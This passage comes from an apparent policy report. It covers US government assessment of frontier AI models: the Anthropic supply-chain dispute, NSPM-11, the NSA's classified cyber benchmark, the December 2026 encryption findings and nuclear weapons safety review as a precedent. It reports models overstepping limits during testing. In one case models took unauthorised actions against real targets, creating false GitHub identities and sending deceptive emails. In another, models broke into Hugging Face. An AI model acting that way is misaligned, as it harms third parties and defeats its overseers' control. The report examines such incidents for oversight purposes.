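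The government argued that a supplier able to alter a model is a risk, particularly when it disagrees with its customer about what the model should do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could change Claude's guardrails and weights, and might disable or alter the model during military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defended the designation, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

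Little evidence supported the fear that Anthropic would tamper with a model during an operation, since it cannot reach a deployed model. Future versions are a more serious concern, because the Pentagon will want newer models and each one gives its developer a chance to change the model's behavior in ways that tests may miss. But this applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. By the government's account, Anthropic differed from other developers because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

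Hegseth had invoked two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the older law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch, and the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive, intentionally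 subversive acts and not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The exclusion remains in force until a court or the Pentagon decides otherwise.

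The judges were worried partly by how little is known about the model. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". A joint assessment would not explain how the model works, but it could measure failure rates for particular uses, which would be more specific than a general fear of unpredictability. The law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority nevertheless accepted Hegseth's "clean break", and thought that the alternative, "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude", would bring delay, expense and uncertainty. A joint assessment would be roughly that kind of inquiry, although it could start with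 the few uses where failures matter most.

### The June 2026 memorandum

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June, made part of the Pentagon's position general policy by barring suppliers from disabling or changing AI systems without approval. Claude, as Anthropic describes it, already satisfies this rule once the Pentagon has deployed it. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the rule, because a company that runs and updates the classifiers around a model can presumably block requests. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary the White House issued with the memorandum, describes the rule as barring changes "without prior approval". OpenAI could therefore keep its safety stack if the Pentagon approved its updates, but it would no longer have full discretion over them. It is unclear how OpenAI and the Pentagon have resolved this.

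The rule could make joint assessment harder. The surest way for a supplier to comply is to hand over a finished model and keep no connection to it, which would leave the supplier no more able than Anthropic to see how its model performs. Because the memorandum restricts control but not observation, an agency could avoid this by letting the developer see failures without letting it change anything.

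The memorandum orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and the order extends to subcontractors. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. An agency could therefore keep testing models with a developer it no longer buys from. To do this with Anthropic, the Pentagon would also have to deal with its own supply chain designation of the company.

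Several of the memorandum's other orders could supply parts of a joint assessment:

| Task | Who must do it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September |
| Roadmap for computing, which should include an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget office | 3 September |
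| Classified annex | Not named | 3 September |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluation | Secretary of War, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management | The same officials | 3 October |
| First steps towards a reserve of outside experts | Office of Personnel Management | 3 October |

Both dates have passed, but it is unclear which deadlines the agencies met. Outsiders may never learn whether they met some of them, because the annex is secret and the test methods go to two White House officials for review before publication, "where appropriate".

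The joint strategy involves only government agencies. The White House memorandum calls for baseline security practices to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of important AI systems. Those practices would help stop an adversary from stealing or corrupting a model, but even a perfectly secure model can misread a document. The test methods are more relevant because they could require agencies to measure failures separately for each use, but the memorandum does not give developers a part in writing them.

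The AI National Security Strategic Reserve would bring in people from outside government to help with AI problems as needed. It could supply reviewers who understand frontier models and work for neither the developer nor the agency. But many of the best-qualified people work for the developers, and the public text contains no rules on conflicts of interest, clearances, or whether members could publish a disagreement.

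The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to cover unintentional losses of performance and technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but no clause in the public text uses the term. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex may contain the related duties. If the annex does require agencies to record and analyse malfunctions, the government will collect the half of the evidence that developers lack, but it will still have to decide whether to share any of it with them.

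A further order gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version, which requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before a weapon system uses AI. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force at signing, even if policy changes later. However, the contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and that clause gives no date for those requirements. If the updated directive is looser, OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about which standard applies.

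The repeal of NSM-25 "and associated guidance" ended the presidential order for classified nuclear and radiological tests, though agencies may have continued them under other authority. Executive Order 14409 deals separately with cyber capability. The repeal also ended the AI Safety Institute's role as developers' main contact. NSPM-11 gives agencies more to do in testing the systems they use, but it does not name a replacement for the institute, so developers have no single office to approach. Its long list of addressees omits the Secretary of Commerce, whose department housed the institute.

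### Will developers report failures frankly?

A developer that lost government business for being candid could lose much more than one contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the company feared that the full set of measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The appeals court thought the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and Judge Lin thought the government was retaliating for public criticism. Neither court found that the government had punished the company for reporting a technical failure. On either account, a developer that reports a flaw privately, and does not insist on a restriction because of it, has less to fear than Anthropic's experience might suggest.

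Other details of the case are more discouraging. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. If officials favor suppliers that raise no concerns, suppliers will probably raise fewer. Michael also cited the fact that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Judge Lin, the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality of the operation, or something else. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. Developers in a joint assessment would routinely have to ask how agencies use their models, but Michael treated one such question as evidence that a supplier might cut off its software.

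The appeals court's ruling may make even ordinary repairs look suspicious. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. If a developer finds that its model gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of question and trains the next version to refuse, that sensible repair fits those definitions. The Secretary would still have to find a significant risk to national security before excluding the company, but a cautious lawyer might advise against describing the repair in much detail.

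In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies who sided with Anthropic warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Their prediction is not evidence that any developer has withheld a report.

A simple calculation shows what would make frankness more likely. Suppose a developer knows of a flaw and cares only about keeping its contract. Let *r* be the chance that it loses the contract if it reports the flaw. If it stays silent, let *d* be the chance that the agency finds the flaw and learns that the developer knew, and *t* the chance that the agency then ends the contract. Reporting is the safer choice when:

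r < d × t

If *d* is 30% and *t* is 90%, for example, the developer will report only when the risk of doing so is below 27%. Real companies also care about their reputations and the people a failure could hurt, so they are more willing to report than this suggests.

On a classified network, *d* may be quite low. An agency's staff may well notice that a model has failed, but they would need to see the developer's internal records or hear from one of its employees to learn that the developer already knew. The standard test methods in NSPM-11 should help agencies find more failures for themselves. But the public text has no provision to reduce *r*, such as a promise that a failure will not count against a company that reports it promptly.

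## The NSA's classified benchmark for frontier models

On 2 June 2026, three days before he signed NSPM-11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release, so that officials can measure how good the models are at attacking computer systems. The test is classified and, like the NNSA's tests of Claude, concerns misuse, not reliability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, has the leading role.

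### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities. The three departments also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, had only a consultative role.

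The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA's director and two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. It is not quite clear which determination this means. The sentence follows a clause about the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets the threshold. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reads it more broadly, as also letting the director decide which models meet the threshold.

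Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and could use the model to strengthen their defences. Officials help choose the partners. Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners' early access, so the public may wait a good deal longer. Some news reports instead described the 30 days as coming before public release.

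The order bars officials from treating this section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but it leaves the government's other powers alone. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the same month. This effectively took both models off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security. Developers would presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer their next models. The order also creates no rights that a court could enforce, so a developer that thinks a verdict is wrong cannot use the order to challenge it.

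Officials must share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not explain that phrase, so they could share a full set of scores or only whether a model is "covered". Suppose the benchmark had 100 tasks and a threshold of 50 successes (the real format is secret). A model that would succeed on 45% of such tasks in the long run would still reach 50 by luck about 18% of the time. A developer that saw the score could ask for a second run, but one told only that its model was "covered" would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

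Underestimating a model's abilities is probably more dangerous than overestimating them. A model's performance on hard cyber tasks depends heavily on the tools, instructions and computing time that testers give it, and its developer has the most practice at getting good results. If the NSA's testers get less out of the model than a skilled attacker eventually will, they will place it below a threshold it can pass. The developer could correct them only if it knew roughly what they had tried.

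### The Commerce Department's testing centre

Before the order, developers gave their unreleased models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Trump administration's name for the AI Safety Institute. Insurance Journal reported in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had agreements with the centre since 2024. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, so its testers could see what a model could do even where it would normally refuse.

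The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The new order does not close either gap, because it keeps participation voluntary and adds official secrecy. The Research Service warned that major developers could decline to take part, or that 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

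The NSA has knowledge that a civilian centre is unlikely to have. A civilian tester can check whether a model finds a known kind of software flaw, but the NSA can also judge whether an attack would work against real targets' defences and whether foreign intelligence services can already do the same thing without AI. A model that only matches what those services can already do adds less risk than one that gives them a new capability. But the order does not require the NSA to give developers anything like the NNSA's list of indicators.

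### The unpublished framework

The order called for a framework to govern the voluntary part of the process. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reported that they did so jointly. The companies asked the government not to interfere with their A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a model, and the White House agreed. The next day officials discussed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

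Most of what outsiders know about the benchmark's contents comes from unnamed people. Nolan reported that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither phrase seemed clearly defined. Officials from several agencies run the review. They want models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the results are more relevant to the product, but there is little time to fix any problems they find.

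The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers, who publish many of the best ones, would be very unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test. But American open-weight models would also be left out, and their developers cannot recall them after release if they turn out to be dangerous.

During the review, officials reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access in detail and limit its use by the company's own employees. The limit has a sensible purpose, because a company can do harm with a model it uses only internally. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models, including an unreleased one, had broken into another company, Hugging Face. However, if the limit also keeps the developer's engineers out of the testing, the NSA loses the help of the people who know best where to look.

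Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August. They asked how officials would decide whether a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and foreign governments towards Chinese ones.

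Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It sought the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

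Its letter of 30 October came with an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The index describes another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, as identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. If that description fits the earliest of them, dated 25 June, officials were treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework.

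The government withheld the framework partly on the ground that it is classified, but the order itself classifies the benchmark, not the framework. The government's claim is also hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark to Axios in August that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them.

The NSA wants more than the order offers. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In December, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several", which he did not name. If his report is right, the scheme is formally voluntary but largely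 not so in practice.

### Should the NSA hold the test?

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense. A published set of hard hacking tasks would help attackers measure and improve their own systems. It would also stop working as a test, because developers could train their models on it, either deliberately or by accident once copies had spread online. Some tasks may also depend on unpatched flaws in real software.

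These reasons are much weaker for the framework. Rules about who may use a submitted model, who decides whether it is covered and how its developer can object would not help anyone break into a computer. Officials could black out any passage that would, but they told Protect Democracy that they could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The secrecy puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped to shape the rules, while a company that was not at the August meeting cannot tell whether its next model will need a month's review.

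The argument for putting the NSA in charge is mostly about skill. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red team the top models. This seems an exaggeration given the Commerce centre's 40 evaluations, but it is hard to think of another agency that both breaks codes and defends classified networks. The NSA's staff already have clearances and secure workplaces, so the government would not have to build a new institution while the models keep improving.

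If the director both sets the threshold and applies it, though, the checks are weak. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but not to get their agreement. A director who wanted to designate or spare a particular model could move the threshold, and few people outside the government would be able to notice. An honest error would be just as hard to catch, because the person best placed to see it is the one who chose the threshold. If the threshold is too high, the resulting errors will all be in the same direction.

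The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so a model that is very good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. A designation gives the government up to a month with such a model before the trusted partners get it. If the model finds a serious flaw in widely used software during that month, the agency's defenders will want the flaw repaired, but its hackers may want it kept quiet. This does not show that the NSA has misused the process, but the public could not tell if it had.

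Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Others would bring in outside assessors. If a civilian agency made the decision, the people who supply the secret evidence would no longer also give the verdict. The agency would still need the NSA's knowledge to judge many cyber risks, so the need for secrecy would remain.

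### The British arrangement

Britain divides the work in roughly this way. Its AI Security Institute, part of the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on threats to computer systems, is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The institute has close ties to developers. Microsoft, for instance, has signed similar agreements with the institute and the Commerce centre.

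A civilian institute can tell the public what went wrong in its tests. Nolan reported in August that the British institute had counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests the month before. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute admitted that it had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, and that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had acted against real targets. The finding was embarrassing for the institute as well as the companies, but other testers need this kind of information. The NSA might have circulated the same finding among people with clearances, which most of the engineers who run such tests do not have.

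The institute's position also has a drawback when an assessment depends on secret information. When the United States warned of new weaknesses in encryption in December 2026, the British assessment came from the Cyber Security Centre, which has the intelligence connections, even though the discovery had come from the companies whose models the institute tests. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

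### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

AI companies had published cryptographic research before. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks affected no system in use, so publishing them did little harm. On 30 November the company also published work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

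The government was alarmed by different discoveries, which Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the new standards are unaffected. According to VandeHei, the private discussions had been going on since summer. The companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told both the NSA and the Commerce centre that they had not broken the encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

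The government had given its own assessment three days earlier. In Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director are quoted as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The two messages seem to conflict, but a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how both can be right. Let *x* be the number of years that a message must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break it. An adversary can record messages now and decode them later, so the secret is at risk if:

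x + y > z

In one invented case, a card payment must stay secret for two years and the bank needs one year to change its encryption, so the payment is at risk only if an attack arrives within three years. In another, an informant's name must stay secret for 30 years and the agency needs four years to change its encryption, so the name is at risk if an attack arrives within 34 years. If a discovery cut the estimate of *z* from 40 years to ten, the payment would still be safe but the informant's name would now be at risk. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, made a similar distinction when he told journalists that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" and that people need not worry about their bank accounts.

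The companies knew the weaknesses and how quickly their models were improving, which are the main things needed to revise *z*. Only governments knew *x* and *y* for their secret systems, and whether an adversary had been recording the traffic. So this was in substance a joint assessment. It led the NSA to issue detailed guidance, and Anthropic and OpenAI to bring forward the switch in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. But researchers took their alarming findings to officials they knew, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the assessment went through the benchmark.

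It is less clear how well anyone checked the assessment. Whitehouse called the discovery "new" and "valid", which is useful confirmation from a second government, but he did not say how his centre reached that view. By contrast, Anthropic gave its lattice results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publication, and the panel publicly concluded that the results did not threaten cryptography in use.

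*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the secrecy over the other discoveries has caused panic and could lead to rushed, expensive upgrades. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Others have been guessing. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both of the main types of encryption on the web were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that there is an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type. If he is right, the secrecy has hidden little from foreign intelligence services, which can read the same guidance.

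Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. If it had been using them to read foreign messages, it would have had a reason to keep them secret. Whitehouse's use of the word "new" is some evidence that the NSA didn't already know, but he may have known only what the Americans had told him.

The administration asked the companies to pause this research partly because officials feared that China could steal it, according to VandeHei. Citing Reuters, Constantin (2026) reported in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work, and that the NSA might require security clearances for future research and a first look at the findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributed the account of the proposed restrictions to two people familiar with the matter. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was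 holding the technology back, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, but the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

A short pause could be reasonable while defenders replace the weak encryption, since a stolen method would be very valuable to an adversary. But the companies argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and industry and independent experts told Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that controls would hurt national security. A pause would also deprive the government of information. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses by testing their models' abilities before release, and if they stop testing,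 neither they nor the NSA will know what the next model can do.

The request may also affect what companies report. Anthropic and OpenAI came forward promptly, which is encouraging evidence that developers will share serious findings. If they lose control of a line of research as a result, the next company with a serious finding may take longer to report it.

A company cryptographer with a clearance could learn which secret systems depend on a weak algorithm and help decide what to fix first. But the government usually gives clearances only to US citizens, which would exclude many of the companies' researchers. And if the NSA saw results first and could withhold them, outside cryptographers would see a paper like Anthropic's on lattices only when the agency agreed.

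## How US nuclear weapons are assessed by their designers and their users

Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have for decades assessed the country's warheads together with the armed forces that would use them, and this is the closest precedent for a joint assessment of AI. The scientists already hold the clearances that many company cryptographers could not get. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, design the part of the warhead that explodes. Sandia, a third laboratory, designs most of the rest, including the safety switches, and fits each warhead to its missile or aircraft. Laboratory scientists know how a warhead can fail, while the Air Force and the Navy know how they store, move and load it, and what might happen to it on the way.

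### The stockpile-to-target sequence

Each type of nuclear weapon has a document that describes its journey from storage to use. The Department of Energy's *Stockpile-to-Target Sequence (STS)* defines this document as covering the logistics of delivering the weapon and the physical conditions involved. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), the military services write this document and a companion document listing the weapon's requirements, such as the size of its explosion. The laboratory directors then certify that the warhead meets both.

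The sequence includes normal conditions, in which the weapon must keep working, and abnormal ones, in which it may stop working but must not go off. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang 2012) gives lightning, submersion and burning aircraft fuel or missile propellant as examples of abnormal conditions. The services can describe such a fire by its temperature and duration, and an engineer can design for it without knowing the bomber's target. A similar document for AI could describe the inputs a model will receive, and how badly damaged or deceptive they may be, without describing the operation.

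The two departments still use slightly different language. The Department of Energy's *Abnormal Environment* gives the term two meanings. In the department's own operations, it means conditions that nobody expects to occur, while in the Pentagon's it means conditions in which the weapon may lose some reliability, however likely those conditions are.

A list of conditions can also omit ones that its writers did not foresee. In December 1964 a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident on an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons were exposed to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Wolfgang, a Sandia engineer, writes that the accident showed the need for a systematic way to make weapons safe, instead of designing each one for particular conditions.

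### One in a million

Two worse accidents followed. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and in January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland. Each B-52 carried four nuclear weapons. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both spread radioactive material over a wide area.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, reproduces them:

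- In normal conditions, before the signal that prepares the weapon for use, the chance must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ per accident or exposure.

Under a companion rule from April 1968, if the conventional explosive surrounding the plutonium goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

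There have been too few accidents to check these figures against experience. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. With 95% confidence, that record shows only that the chance of an explosion is below about 9% per accident, and this upper bound is 90,000 times the limit. The evidence is weaker still because some of the early bombs did not have their nuclear material inserted.

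Testing is not a practical way to show that a safety device fails less than once in a million times. By the rule of three, engineers would need about three million tests without a failure. Wolfgang's estimate is lower, at tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but that is still far more than the factories would ever make.

Sandia's answer, which it developed in 1972, was to build the small probability out of larger ones that engineers can test. The design has three principles:

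1. Isolation. A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the weapon and keeps out stray electricity. The only ways through it are two switches called strong links, which should stay off even in a severe accident.
2. Incompatibility. The strong links respond only to signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. One needs a specific code from an operator, and the other needs the motion of the weapon's proper flight.
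3. Inoperability. A weak link, such as a capacitor that the weapon cannot fire without, breaks permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links can survive.

According to the Drell panel, tests and analysis give confidence that a single strong link will fail less than once in a thousand accidents over a very broad range of conditions. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

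10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

Multiplying is correct only if the failures are uncorrelated, just as it was for a model's failure rate and the loss from each failure. Suppose each strong link still fails once in a thousand accidents, but one accident in 100,000 is violent enough to defeat both together. The chance that both fail is then about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the limit, even though testing either one alone would give the same result as before. Designers include the weak link so that a fire disables the weapon before it gets hot enough to threaten both strong links. This should work if the weak link heats up at least as quickly as the strong links, so designers put all three in the same place.

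The argument is ingenious, but the limits are still not measurements. The Drell panel wrote that it "remains physically impossible" to confirm such figures for every contingency, because nobody can foresee all the accidents or model every connection in such a complex system. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, adds that these assessments are subjective and may not deal adequately with human error. The figures are more useful for organising criticism. A reviewer who doubts the 1 in 10⁶ figure can ask what might make both strong links fail at once, and the designers must have an answer.

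### Committees of designers and users

According to a Department of Defense safety manual, the Pentagon sets the numerical limits and the Department of Energy puts them into practice. People from both departments work together in two kinds of committee. A Project Officers Group, with members from the laboratories, the NNSA and the military, coordinates work on one type of weapon throughout its life. A Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group studies the whole system, including the aircraft or missile and the crew's procedures, and writes the safety rules.

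The safety groups apply four standards, which require "positive measures" to prevent an accident from producing a nuclear explosion, to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without authority, to prevent anyone from arming or launching one by mistake, and to keep the weapon secure. The groups also consider probabilistic risk assessments, which use the frequency and severity of accidents and the number of people exposed to identify where further precautions would help.

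These committees come close to a joint assessment, but the Drell panel found them poorly set up. The service that would use the weapon always chaired both kinds and usually employed most of the members. An officer who called the service's new missile unsafe would be contradicting the people who decide on promotions. The government had added a more senior safety committee in 1989, but it had a similar problem. The law required its chair to be an active officer. At that time the chair was a one-star admiral, and some of the members outranked the chair with two stars.

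Pentagon policy was also vague about the balance these people had to strike. It called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which left open how much range or explosive power a service should give up for safety. The panel wanted to change the burden of proof so that a weapon's designers and users would have to show that it was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

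### The annual assessment

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Three years later President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment to check that the weapons stayed safe and reliable without such tests, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in the defence act for fiscal year 2003. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories each write a letter on the safety, reliability and performance of every type of weapon. The head of Strategic Command, the military command that plans the use of long-range nuclear weapons, writes one too, which also judges the stockpile's military effectiveness and discusses what could make up for a defective weapon. Each letter must state whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing.

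Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, describes the calendar at Los Alamos and in Washington:

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| February | Los Alamos director | Appoints a red team from all three laboratories |
| April to August | Livermore teams | Report on the four Los Alamos weapons, then brief the Los Alamos director |
| June | Strategic Command's advisers | Hear from the laboratories, the services and the NNSA |
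| Late July | Los Alamos and Sandia | Issue a technical report on each weapon |
| By 30 September | Los Alamos director | Signs the letter |
| By 1 December | Head of Strategic Command | Signs a separate letter |
| By 1 February | Secretaries of Energy and Defense | Send the President their conclusions with the letters |
| By 15 March | President | Forwards everything to Congress |

The Secretaries may add their own views but must pass on the letters unaltered. A laboratory director can therefore tell the President about a flaw in a weapon that the Pentagon values without the Pentagon softening the wording. This seems the most useful feature for AI, where a developer's warning could easily be left out of an agency's summary. Officials told GAO that they would report an urgent problem at once rather than wait for the yearly letters.

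Weapon designers and military users bring their knowledge together well before anyone signs an assessment. The NNSA gives Strategic Command estimates of each warhead's reliability, meaning the chance that it produces the right yield at the target after going through the stockpile-to-target sequence. The military services calculate the reliability of the whole system, including the missile or aircraft, and Strategic Command's planners use that figure in the war plan. An advisory group, mostly of retired laboratory staff, officers and contractors, questions all sides at a conference in June that lasts about a week, and tells the commander where it disagrees with the laboratories.

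Los Alamos and Livermore also estimate how close each critical part of a warhead is to failing. Suppose a part must deliver at least 100 units of energy and a computer model predicts 130, a margin of 30. If the prediction could be wrong by 10 units, the margin is three times the uncertainty and the part looks reliable. If it could be wrong by 40, the part might deliver less than the required 100. The laboratories want the margin to be sufficiently larger than the uncertainty, so a director can lose confidence in a weapon that has not changed if a model turns out to be less accurate than previously thought.

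The U.S. Code requires the red teams to "challenge" the technical reports. GAO found that the teams could interview laboratory employees without first telling managers, and that some members were retired, which people saw as making them more independent. The teams could tell a director that a calculation looked wrong, but they had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments to check it.

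Review by the rival laboratory is more detailed. Livermore's teams assess Los Alamos's weapons with their own methods and computer models, and report directly to the Los Alamos director. Los Alamos does the same for Livermore. The laboratories' directors and the NNSA started this process in 2008, and Congress later authorised and funded it. The laboratories had tried a more thorough review in 1996 and 1997, when separate teams independently examined every part of the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The laboratories replaced it with smaller reviews, which they thought less cumbersome.

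### What the National Academies found

Congress asked for an outside opinion on all this reviewing. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) estimated that each laboratory takes part in some 800 reviews a year of nuclear weapons and the science behind them. About half involve only the laboratory's own staff. (JASON, a standing group of scientists with clearances, has also studied the warheads from outside.)

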